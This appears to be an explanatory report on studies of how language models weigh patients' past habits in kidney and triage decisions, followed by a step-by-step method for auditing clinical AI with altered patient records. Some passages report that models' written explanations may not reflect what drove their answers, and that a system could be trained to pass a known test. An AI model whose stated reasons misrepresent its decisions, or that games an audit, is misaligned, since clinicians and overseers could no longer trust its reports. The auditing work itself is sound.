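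Haiku's choices roughly fit a rule against punitive criteria, since it gave smoking no weight as a cause of illness but counted it as a surgical risk. The other models' random choices are harder to assess because the case description didn't include how much surgical risk B still had. B had already quit smoking, and quitting a few weeks before surgery removes part of that risk. If the remaining risk was substantial, choosing at random meant ignoring a legitimate medical difference.

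### Why older models favored the lighter drinker

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had very different results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared older models with people in three sets of kidney cases.

In one set, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. These details make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The 289 human respondents generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, so they would have given a kidney to a 70-year-old with a history of cancer over a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger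 patient.

Another set included the number of serious crimes a patient had committed. Models often let nothing outweigh a worse criminal record, even where people would also consider the patient's children or drinking. Criminal history does very little to predict how long a kidney will last, so this looks more like a judgment of character than a medical one.

The older models also rarely avoided choosing between patients. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the cases, but the models hardly ever did. Changing the option to "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

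| | Earlier study | August 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Newest models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| How the patients differed | Age, drinking, dependents, health or criminal record, alone or combined | One past habit |
| Effect of the habit on the outcome | Left open | Stated to be equal in the kidney choice |
| Way to avoid choosing | Coin flip, in some tests | Random choice, always offered |
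| Usual result | The lighter drinker, if drinking was the only difference | A random choice |

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to other differences between the patients. The earlier study's cases gave models acceptable grounds for a decision, such as age, that their own cases lacked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study included pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. Models still favored the lighter drinker, and they seldom chose a coin flip when they had that option.

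Two explanations remain for the difference between the older and newer results. The newer cases state that the habit won't affect the outcome, whereas a model in the older study could reasonably predict that five drinks a day would shorten the life of the patient or the kidney. The newer models may also have learned in training to avoid penalizing patients. It would be easy to test these explanations by giving old and new models the same pair of patients with and without the doctor's statement about equal prospects, but nobody has. Until someone does, the results are only weak evidence that models once punished drinkers or that they have since stopped.

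### Agreement with the public as a target

Developers can make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on the decisions of 132 people, who had each decided 40 kidney cases. They used 30 of each person's decisions for training and held back 10 for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the held-back choices before fine-tuning and 77% after it, about as many as a simple decision tree built from the same data.

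Before the training, these small models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards they did so about as often. The training also taught them to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

The models learned which patient people chose, but not whether people were predicting medical outcomes or assigning blame. A hospital that used such a model would get a single number that mixed the public's medical guesses with its blame, and could not remove the blame later.

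There are still reasons to want models to agree with the public. Hosseini and colleagues worry that partial agreement could mislead doctors. A doctor who sees a model describe a patient as responsible for their illness may expect its recommendation to follow from that, and may not notice that it applies a different principle when it allocates the organ. Dickerson and colleagues object that the models' answers are too uniform. In their first set of cases, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with at most about 6% of any model's, so a single confident recommendation can hide disagreement among people.

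Doctors need to know which principle a system applies, and a hospital can tell them by publishing its rule. A system that applies a published rule should give uniform answers, because two patients with the same record ought to get the same priority. But uniform answers are harmful when they settle a moral question that nobody with authority has decided.

The case against using agreement with the public as the target is that it would reward models for penalizing patients for fault. A model that perfectly matched the respondents in the kidney experiment would cut B's chance from 50% to 18% for a past habit with no bearing on the outcome. GPT-5.4-mini would also rank among the best models tested, although it often gave the kidney to B for no apparent reason. A hospital that has ruled out fault as a criterion, as NICE and Sweden have, should test whether a model follows that decision. In the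 kidney choice, a rule that ignores fault calls for a lottery. On that test, the public would score about 29% and most of the models close to 100%.

A hospital that wants the public's help in choosing between defensible rules should ask people about the principle and write the answer into its rule. A model trained on thousands of individual choices would also reflect whatever else influenced those choices.

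### Random choice as fairness or evasion

A model that chooses randomly between two patients might be treating them as equals or avoiding a sensitive question. Developers train models to avoid answers that seem discriminatory, and "decide randomly" is a safe answer.

Hosseini and colleagues changed the wording of the third option for five of the models. The models picked it in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 77.8% when it was "leave it to chance" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin", but only 59.1% when it was "decline to choose". The drop suggests that models prefer giving both patients a chance to opting out. But they still declined to choose in most trials where that was the third option, even though declining gets the kidney to no one, so some of their preference for chance looks like reluctance to decide.

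The researchers also read the reasoning that five models produced in 450 trials. In 279 of them, the model rated B highly responsible but still chose randomly. In 97% of those, it acknowledged B's responsibility and gave fairness as its reason for setting that aside. This is suggestive, but a keyword search did most of the sorting, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its answer. When each question came in a separate conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. Both patients were chosen more often as a result, so the change wasn't simply a return to penalizing B.

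Choosing randomly was right for two patients with equal need and equal prospects, whatever led the model to do it. The real test is a case in which the patient with the bad habit would gain more, and none of these experiments included one. Suppose a kidney would raise a former smoker's chance of surviving five years by 60 percentage points and a lifelong non-smoker's by 50. A model that ignores fault and counts benefit should choose the former smoker. Choosing randomly here would avoid the decision, and about 5 fewer patients would survive five years for every 100 such choices.

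Other research suggests that models can put too much weight on equal treatment. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. Each dilemma had two medically defensible options, and the researchers labeled each option by the value it mainly served: the patient's benefit, the patient's own wishes, avoiding harm, or justice toward others. Every model favored justice most, choosing it in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. Among the justice options, the models chose equal distribution of resources more often than priority for the greatest need.

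Zhao and colleagues conclude that models respond too little to how sick a patient is. That may be right, but they define equality by whether an expensive therapy takes too large a share of a limited budget. If a model rejects a $2 million treatment on those grounds, its answer may reflect the treatment's cost rather than a disregard for need.

The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. The odds that OpenAI's GPT models would favor the patient's own wishes were 5.7 times higher when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. The researchers didn't change the decision-maker within otherwise identical cases, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of cases committees handle. If the difference persists in a controlled test, two hospitals could get different advice about the same patient because one mentioned its ethics committee.

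Telling a model to be fair doesn't settle its priorities. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three older models to divide sets of objects fairly among people who valued them differently. They scored each division by its total value and by an equality standard, which requires that nobody prefer another person's share once one object is removed from it. GPT-4o reached 92% of the highest possible total value but only 35% of the equality standard. An established algorithm fully met the equality standard and reached 86% of the total value. So when asked to be fair, these models mostly favored total value, while the models in the rare-disease study leaned toward equality.

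The best remedy was to state the goal as a mathematical problem without the word "fair". GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro then stopped giving up equality for total value, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so. A hospital should therefore specify numerically how close patients must be to count as tied, and use ordinary software rather than a language model to draw randomly between them. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models choose poorly at random even in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

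### From two patients to a waiting list

A model's behavior when choosing between two patients may not carry over to real kidney allocation, where one person on a long list receives the organ. Researchers studying fairness in organ allocation gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro lists of 15 candidates, asking them to pick a single recipient in one task and rank the whole list in another. The candidates' records included medical facts such as blood group and tissue type, and personal ones such as sex, ethnicity and education.

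White candidates made up 41% of the 300 people on the lists. With all the facts available, Claude and GPT-4o each picked a White candidate 40% of the time. When the researchers removed the facts needed to judge a medical match, the share fell to 16% for Claude and 18% for GPT-4o. All three models also ranked women and Asian candidates higher without those facts, and their written explanations gave no sign of a preference for women. The models had to pick or rank someone, so the results don't show whether they would have chosen a lottery. But removing medical information evidently doesn't make a system neutral, which is another reason for it to refuse to rank patients whose records are incomplete.

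The results also depended on whether Claude was asked to choose one person or rank everyone. Hispanic candidates made up 20% of the lists. With all the facts available, Claude picked them only 15% of the time when it had to choose one person, but gave them above-average places when it ranked everyone. An auditor could therefore conclude that Claude disfavored Hispanic candidates or favored them, depending on whether they looked at first choices or whole lists. The lower places matter too, because an organ often passes down the list until a center accepts it.

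The models also made medical mistakes. Without worked examples, Gemini approved about a quarter of the pairs in which the kidney didn't suit the candidate. The study didn't cover drinking or other past conduct, so it can't show whether penalties for conduct also change with the form of the question.

A more basic limitation of short invented cases is that they state that two patients have equal prospects, which no medical record does. With real records, the model has to estimate each patient's prospects, and it could be too pessimistic about former drinkers even if it did not blame them. A model that chose randomly in every kidney trial might therefore still rank real drinkers too low. The cases also describe the habit in one neutral sentence, whereas a real note may call the patient "noncompliant" or record a quarrel with a nurse. Experiments that alter real records are better for finding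 these penalties.

The human baseline is also limited, because the respondents were mostly White, took part online and had nothing at stake, and people elsewhere may put less weight on fault. Each model answered every case ten times, but its answers were often nearly the same, so the repeats added little information. The most reliable finding is the broad pattern across models, but a hospital can't assume that the model it buys will fit that pattern.

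Some researchers have started to simulate more of the real selection process. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a system from a Toronto transplant center in which several AI agents, each with its own specialty, act as a selection committee for liver transplants. The system accurately identified patients who were likely to benefit. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether it also penalizes past drinking.

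## Testing a system with altered patient records

A hospital can use a counterfactual test to check how a system treats real patient records. It runs the system on two versions of a record that differ in one detail and compares the results. If a patient ranks first without a history of heroin use and third with it, the history may have lowered their rank by two places.

The change in the system's output could also come from chance, the wording, or a medical fact that the tester altered by accident, and a good test has to rule these out. The steps for doing this matter most for language models, but they also work for trained risk models and written formulas.

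### Step 1: Choose patients whose outcome is known

A change in priority is hard to judge without knowing which patient should have gone first. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how Philip Jarrett and colleagues at the medical center addressed this with past records from the emergency departments of two academic hospitals, in California and Massachusetts. They paired patients who had looked about equally sick on arrival, but only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open models which patient was more likely to deteriorate and who should have priority. With only neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well above chance.

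The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again. They counted a switch as harmful if the model now preferred the other patient. The science journalist Darlene Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that the team ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a psychiatric history caused them in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

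The 9.4% and 9.5% figures are maximums, and the models varied widely. But at a rate of 9.4%, 94 of every 1,000 patients who were about to get worse would lose priority to someone who wasn't.

If altering a record to show frequent visits lowers the patient's risk estimate, the system isn't necessarily penalizing frequent visitors. Among patients with the same vital signs, frequent visitors might deteriorate less often on average, perhaps because some come in with a familiar, stable complaint. A hospital can check this in its own records. Suppose 10% of all patients with certain vital signs deteriorate, but only 9% of the frequent visitors do. A system that lowers its estimate from 10% to 9% for a frequent visitor is following the evidence, even if it is wrong about some individuals, but one that lowers it to 6% has taken off three points too many.

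The tester should also add the same label to the patient who stayed stable. If the label lowers priority no matter who has it, adding it to this patient will make the system look more accurate, so a tester who ran only this version would miss the harm.

Known outcomes are most useful for an emergency department queue, where the main question is who will get worse. For ventilators and organs, the right answer depends on expected benefit, and no patient's record contains outcomes both with and without the treatment. Testers of those systems can still use the other steps, which don't require a known outcome.

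### Step 2: Change the wording and the facts separately

Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions. According to Alexander, the stigmatizing version caused more harmful switches in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of that difference may come from the facts in the descriptions rather than only the wording. In one example from UT Southwestern, the neutral text is "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" and the stigmatizing text is "17 visits in the past 12 months". In another, the neutral description is of a patient on maintenance therapy for opioid addiction, and the stigmatizing one is of a patient who injected heroin that day. A recent injection matters medically because heroin can slow breathing and hide pain.

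Testers can separate the effect of a patient's drug use from the effect of how it is described by writing three versions of each record: one that doesn't mention the drug use, one that reports it neutrally, and one that reports the same facts with contempt. Suppose the patient gets priority in 60% of comparisons with the first version, 56% with the second, and 50% with the third. Mentioning the drug use then lowers the rate by 4 percentage points, and the contemptuous wording lowers it by another 6. The 4-point drop may be justified, but the further drop can't be, because the second and third versions report the same facts.

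Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote one case for each of four conditions (sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia). They then replaced up to 21 phrases with wording that conveyed doubt, blame or contempt, keeping the facts nearly constant and the vital signs and laboratory results identical. In one example, they described a patient who had difficulty getting to the pharmacy for his pills as "intermittently noncompliant" and put "trouble" in scornful quotation marks.

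All nine models tested recommended less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing versions of the patient records. A single stigmatizing sentence changed the recommendations, and more sentences changed them further. Sentences expressing doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on recommended treatment. The stigmatizing wording affected the recommendations far more than the patient's race, gender or age did.

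These were treatment decisions about one patient, so they don't directly measure ranking. Such decisions can still determine who gets ranked, because one option for the cirrhosis patient was referral for transplant evaluation. Each model answered 1,920 questions per condition, but all were versions of one basic case with different names, ages and wording, so the agreement among nine models is better evidence than the number of answers.

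Huang and colleagues then tried two fixes on the model that had done worst in each condition. Extended reasoning reduced the effect without removing it, and helped less when the note contained many stigmatizing phrases. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped even less, although the instructions defined each kind of stigmatizing wording. This fits the finding that models detect such language poorly without training for it. A hospital that instead has a language model fill in a form should test that step too, by changing only the wording of a note and checking that the answers on the form stay the same.

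Referral letters can have similar effects. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues, in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, tested five models on 30 physician-written cases, each phrased three ways. When the letter described the patient as anxious, the models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes 13.1% of the time, compared with 4.5% normally. A dismissive remark from the referring doctor mostly lowered the urgency the models assigned. Race, income and language barriers had no detectable effect.

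Tone can change a model's answers even when the text doesn't insult the patient. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o matched the reference recommendations 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than physicians did, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the text had a colorful tone. Another model lost almost 16 points, while the most stable model never lost more than 3.6. However, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that clinicians changed their recommendations more than models did when the same case appeared as a summary or a conversation. A hospital should therefore give its own staff a short version of the test before deciding that the software is worse.

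### Step 3: Cross past conduct with prognosis

A patient's priority should change when the prognosis changes, but not when only past conduct changes. Testing both requires four versions of a record, with a better and a worse prognosis, each with and without the conduct.

Suppose the competing patient would gain 55 percentage points in five-year survival from a kidney. The tester gives the altered patient a predicted gain of either 60 or 50 points, with or without a history of heavy drinking. In this hypothetical result, each figure is the share of trials in which the altered patient gets the kidney:

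| Altered record | Gain of 60 points | Gain of 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| No drinking history | 95% | 5% |
| Past heavy drinking | 70% | 3% |

The predicted gain is the same for both figures in a column, so the difference between them is the direct effect of drinking. Drinking lowers the figure by 25 points in the first column but by only 2 in the second, where the patient nearly always loses anyway. Averaging the two effects would understate the penalty for the patients it harms, former drinkers with the better prognosis.

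The difference between the figures in a row is the effect of prognosis. A model that chose randomly would score 50% in all four cells. It wouldn't penalize drinkers, but it would fail the test because it ignores benefit. The kidney experiments couldn't detect that failure.

The tester should describe the prognosis in two ways. One set of records can state the predicted gain. Another can instead give the medical facts behind it, such as a normal or abnormal heart scan, to test the model's own estimate.

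The two prognoses also need to be close. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide priority between two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment succeeded. Person A had an 85% chance of success, and Person B had 82.5% or 78.75%. The researchers then added a social fact about each patient, for example that B was a primary caregiver or had a lower income. Both of these facts moved priority toward B, although the researchers had told the models to focus on clinical considerations. The shifts were larger when the chances of success were closer, and there was no meaningful shift when B's chance was 60%.

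These facts were about social circumstances and mostly helped the patient who had them, so the results can't show how the models would treat past drinking. But they do show that a tester who uses only pairs with an obvious answer could wrongly conclude that a model's choices depend only on prognosis, when other facts determine its choices in close cases.

### Step 4: Measure the noise and count switches in both directions

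Language models sometimes change their answers when nothing in the record has changed. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Its decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two identical runs. The rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with drugs such as opioids (17.9%). Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

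A switch rate of 9.4% could therefore be nearly all noise in one system and mostly a real effect in another. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole frequent-visitor effect, because it should have caused just as many switches when Jarrett and colleagues added race or insurance status.

Many models have a temperature setting that controls how random their answers are. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computers always gave the same answer to the same input, but a model hosted by an outside company still didn't. Even a model that always gives the same answer to identical text can change its answer too much when the text changes trivially. The tester therefore needs to try harmless edits to a record as well as rerun it unchanged.

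*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning did so 14.1% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone does not show gender bias. The paper also compared earlier results on gender and writing style with harmless rewording, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method did clearly detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

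A harmless control edit should change about as many words as the edit being tested. If the tester adds "frequent visitor to this department", the control could be "record opened at the main desk". Gibson and colleagues used a similar control, telling the models whether each patient's case number was odd or even, and found no significant shift.

The total number of switches can hide a penalty, so the tester also has to count them by direction. Suppose a model gives a patient priority half the time, and adding a conviction to the record lowers this to 40%. Two runs on the original record will disagree 50% of the time. A run on the original and a run on the altered record will also disagree 50% of the time, so the switch rate is no higher than the noise. But the patient loses priority in 30% of these comparisons and gains it in only 20%. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule:

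expected switch rate = average noise rate of the two records + (change in the chance of priority)²

A 10-point change adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, to the switch rate, so a switch rate within the noise doesn't prove that the system is fair. McNemar's test compares the number of switches in each direction and can detect the imbalance.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, counted both directions for 352 visits to children's emergency departments. They added one fact at a time to each record and compared the triage level with the level for the original. These are some of the results:

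| Model and added fact | More urgent | Less urgent | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, all facts | 20.4% | 20.3% | Almost none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, active substance use | 6.5% | 19.9% | 13.4 points less urgent |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no substance use | 2.3% | 10.8% | 8.5 points less urgent |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, active substance use | 5.1% | 2.6% | 2.6 points more urgent |

The instructions told every model to ignore substance use. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in about 41% of comparisons, but the changes canceled out, so an average would have hidden them. It had also given identical answers in five repeated runs, so reruns alone would not have exposed the problem. The ordinary Qwen model lowered urgency when the record stated that the patient used substances, but it also did so when the record stated that the patient used nothing. The two statements' results differed by about 5 points,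 so the penalty for substance use was smaller than it first appeared.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) applied this comparison to 32 details, including missed appointments and time in jail. Each detail had a favorable and an unfavorable version. For some details, both versions moved GPT-4o-mini's triage level in the same direction, so the model was reacting to the topic more than to the facts. The two versions led to significantly different levels for about three-quarters of the details. Some pairs also changed medical facts. For example, the unfavorable version for insurance added that the patient had delayed care because of the cost, which could mean a more advanced illness.

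Noise is a smaller problem for averages than for individual patients. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), average triage preferences moved by 1.1 points between two identical rounds of testing, compared with 15.0 points when the researchers added text meant to influence the models. A hospital may therefore be able to measure a penalty on a group quite precisely without being able to tell whether it affected a particular patient.

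### Step 5: Test the system as the hospital will use it

The test should use the same model version, instructions and settings as the hospital, and give the model information in the same way. Gibson and colleagues presented the added social fact either in the same conversation as the model's earlier answer or in a new conversation with the complete case. Across four models and eight kinds of fact, this choice significantly affected the size of the shift in 16 of 32 comparisons, when chance alone would produce one or two.

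In 11 of the 16, priority moved further toward Person B when the earlier answer was visible. The reverse was true in the other five, four of which involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. Repeating the case word for word caused no significant shift, so being asked twice didn't explain the change. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the models treated a new sentence as relevant because it had been added.

Hospital records grow piecemeal. A blood test arrives at noon, and an hour later somebody adds a note about a past arrest. The tester should add the arrest in a later message if the system keeps one conversation open for each patient, or in a new conversation if the system starts one with every update. Starting a new conversation each time is simpler to test and keeps an early mistake from influencing later answers.

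Some hospitals may use several AI agents that discuss a case before deciding, like the simulated selection committee for liver transplants in Toronto. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of five agents on 120 real emergency cases, changing only the patient's race between versions of each case. They combined five models with four arrangements, in which agents read everyone's answers, their neighbors' answers, only the previous agent's answer, or answers passed through a central agent.

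All 20 combinations gave Black patients slightly more urgent triage than otherwise identical White patients. The largest average gap was 0.069 of a triage level, or about 7 patients in 100 moved up one level. The gap is unlikely to be chance, since it favored Black patients in 57 of 60 repeated runs and was zero in the other three. It is consistent with the null result for race from Jarrett and colleagues, because they were looking for switches that harmed the sicker patient, and a label that raised that patient's priority would cause few of those.

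Discussion did not reliably reduce the gap, and for every model at least one arrangement left it unchanged or larger. Usual remedies such as adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing racial terms from its input, made almost no difference because the earlier agents' triage levels already reflected the patient's race. Another, asking every agent to correct its own bias, widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

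The agents' explanations did not reveal the problem. In one set of runs, 62 of 720 pairs ended with different triage levels for the two versions of the patient. None of the 1,983 explanations for those decisions mentioned race.

Wang and colleagues reduced disagreement between agents by 67% to 94% by giving each a different version of the patient's record and letting them read one another's answers. They also tried withholding race from every agent, which removes the gap by design and barely changed accuracy. Withholding is the obvious choice for a fact that the rule bars, though other details in the record may still reveal it. In either case, the hospital should test the agents' final joint decision, because approving each model separately is weak evidence of what they will decide together.

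### How many comparisons to run

Suppose harmless edits change the ranking 2% of the time, and the hospital wants to detect a detail that changes it 5% of the time. The number of comparisons in each group is approximately:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.05 and p₂ is 0.02. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm (the significance level), and z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). This gives 7.85 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 comparisons with the detail and another 585 with a harmless edit.

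If a hospital tests 18 details, none of which has any effect, and the tests are independent, it has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by 18, which raises z₁ to 2.99 and the number of comparisons to about 1,100 per group. All 18 details can share one group of harmless edits, so the whole test needs 19 groups, or about 20,900 comparisons. The study by Jarrett and colleagues was roughly ten times as large, but it covered three models and two hospitals.

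The number of pairs needed to test for direction depends on the gap between the share of patients who lose priority and the share who gain it. If a detail causes 4% to lose priority and 1% to gain it, about 430 pairs are enough at the uncorrected level. If 3% lose priority and 2% gain it, the tester needs about 3,900 pairs, even though the total affected is still 5%.

These figures assume that each comparison involves a different patient. Ten versions of each of 60 records provide less information than 600 separate patients, because a record that is a close call in one version will probably be a close call in the others. For example, if a tester makes five comparisons per patient and the results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the number of comparisons needed rises from 585 to 1,755, which requires 351 patients.

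Small tests can be falsely reassuring. A detail that changes the ranking 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of causing no switches in 100 comparisons. In the audit by Aljohani and colleagues, the fine-tuned model changed its answer for 3.4% of records labeled Hispanic and 4.8% of those labeled White. With 352 records, that is a difference of only five children. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the smallest effect its test could have detected next to each estimate. Hospitals should do the same, because finding no penalty means little if the test could only have detected one of 10 points or more.

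### False passes and false alarms

A system can pass this test by learning to ignore every mention of alcohol. That would be dangerous for a patient who drank heavily until yesterday, because withdrawal can cause seizures and death within days. Similarly, a system that ignores missed appointments could leave a patient who has skipped two dialysis sessions in the waiting room, even though that patient may have enough potassium in the blood to stop the heart.

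The tester should therefore include details that ought to raise priority. When Aljohani and colleagues added an active seizure to the records, their fine-tuned model raised the urgency every time, while the model it was built from did so 86% of the time. With severe pain, the figures were 90% and 64%. These results show that the fine-tuned model was not ignoring all added details. For a system meant to disregard past drinking, a better check would use two records. Both would mention heavy drinking, but only one would add shaking, sweating and a last drink the day before, which should raise that patient's priority.

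An incomplete edit can also lead to a false pass. If the tester deletes "alcohol use disorder" but leaves a prescription for a drug that treats it, the edited record still points to the disorder, so the two versions may rank the same even if the system penalizes it. Testers should search for related prescriptions, diagnoses and clinic names before running a comparison.

Testing one detail at a time misses bias that depends on a combination of details. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each emergency patient, covering every combination of two sexes and six racial categories. The differences they found between men and women were larger in some racial groups than in others. Past conduct could interact with other facts in the same way. For instance, a model might disregard drug use in a patient with a job and a family but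 count it against someone who is homeless. Nobody can test every combination, so a hospital should start with those common among its own patients.

Most false alarms arise when an edit changes more than the tester intended. Adding "arrived by ambulance" may properly raise urgency, and adding "lives alone" may matter when staff decide whether it is safe to send the patient home. Two clinicians should read each pair without seeing the system's answer and judge whether the patients deserve the same priority. If they disagree, the pair belongs in a separate group. The tester should also discard records that the edit has made contradictory, such as one that lists three admissions for alcohol withdrawal for a lifelong non-drinker.

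### Monitoring after release

A passing result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. The developer may update a hosted model, or the hospital may edit the instructions or start using a new template for nurses' notes. The hospital should repeat the same test after each change, before the new version affects patients. It should also keep some of the altered records secret, because a developer who has seen them all could train the system to pass.

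A hospital can also test the system on current patients without affecting their care. Each day, software could copy 20 randomly chosen records, change one detail in each and rank the copies in the background. At that rate, the hospital would have 585 comparisons after about a month. Staff should never see the altered copies, and the software should delete them once it has recorded the result.

Outcomes can reveal mistakes that testing with altered records doesn't. Suppose the system gave 200 former heavy drinkers an average 60% chance of surviving with a ventilator, and all of them got one. About 120 should survive. If 140 do, the predictions were probably too low, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 such groups. If the predictions for other patients are accurate, the system has been underrating former drinkers.

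This check covers only patients who got the treatment. The system may have treated others even more unfairly by ranking them too low to receive it. Their deaths would then seem to confirm its low estimates, and a developer who retrained the model on those records without accounting for treatment would reproduce the penalty. The lottery for ties provides some protection because it assigns ventilators at random among patients with nearly equal predictions, so the hospital can compare how former drinkers and other patients did after receiving one. A large penalty could still keep former drinkers out of the lottery, so the hospital should also check how often they qualify compared with patients who have similar measurements.

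Before release, the hospital should decide which test results require suspending the system and who has the authority to suspend it. One possible limit is a net loss of priority of more than 2 percentage points for any barred fact, confirmed in a second sample so that a chance result doesn't shut the system down. The hospital also needs a way to rank patients by hand during a suspension, or staff will be under pressure to keep using a system that has failed.
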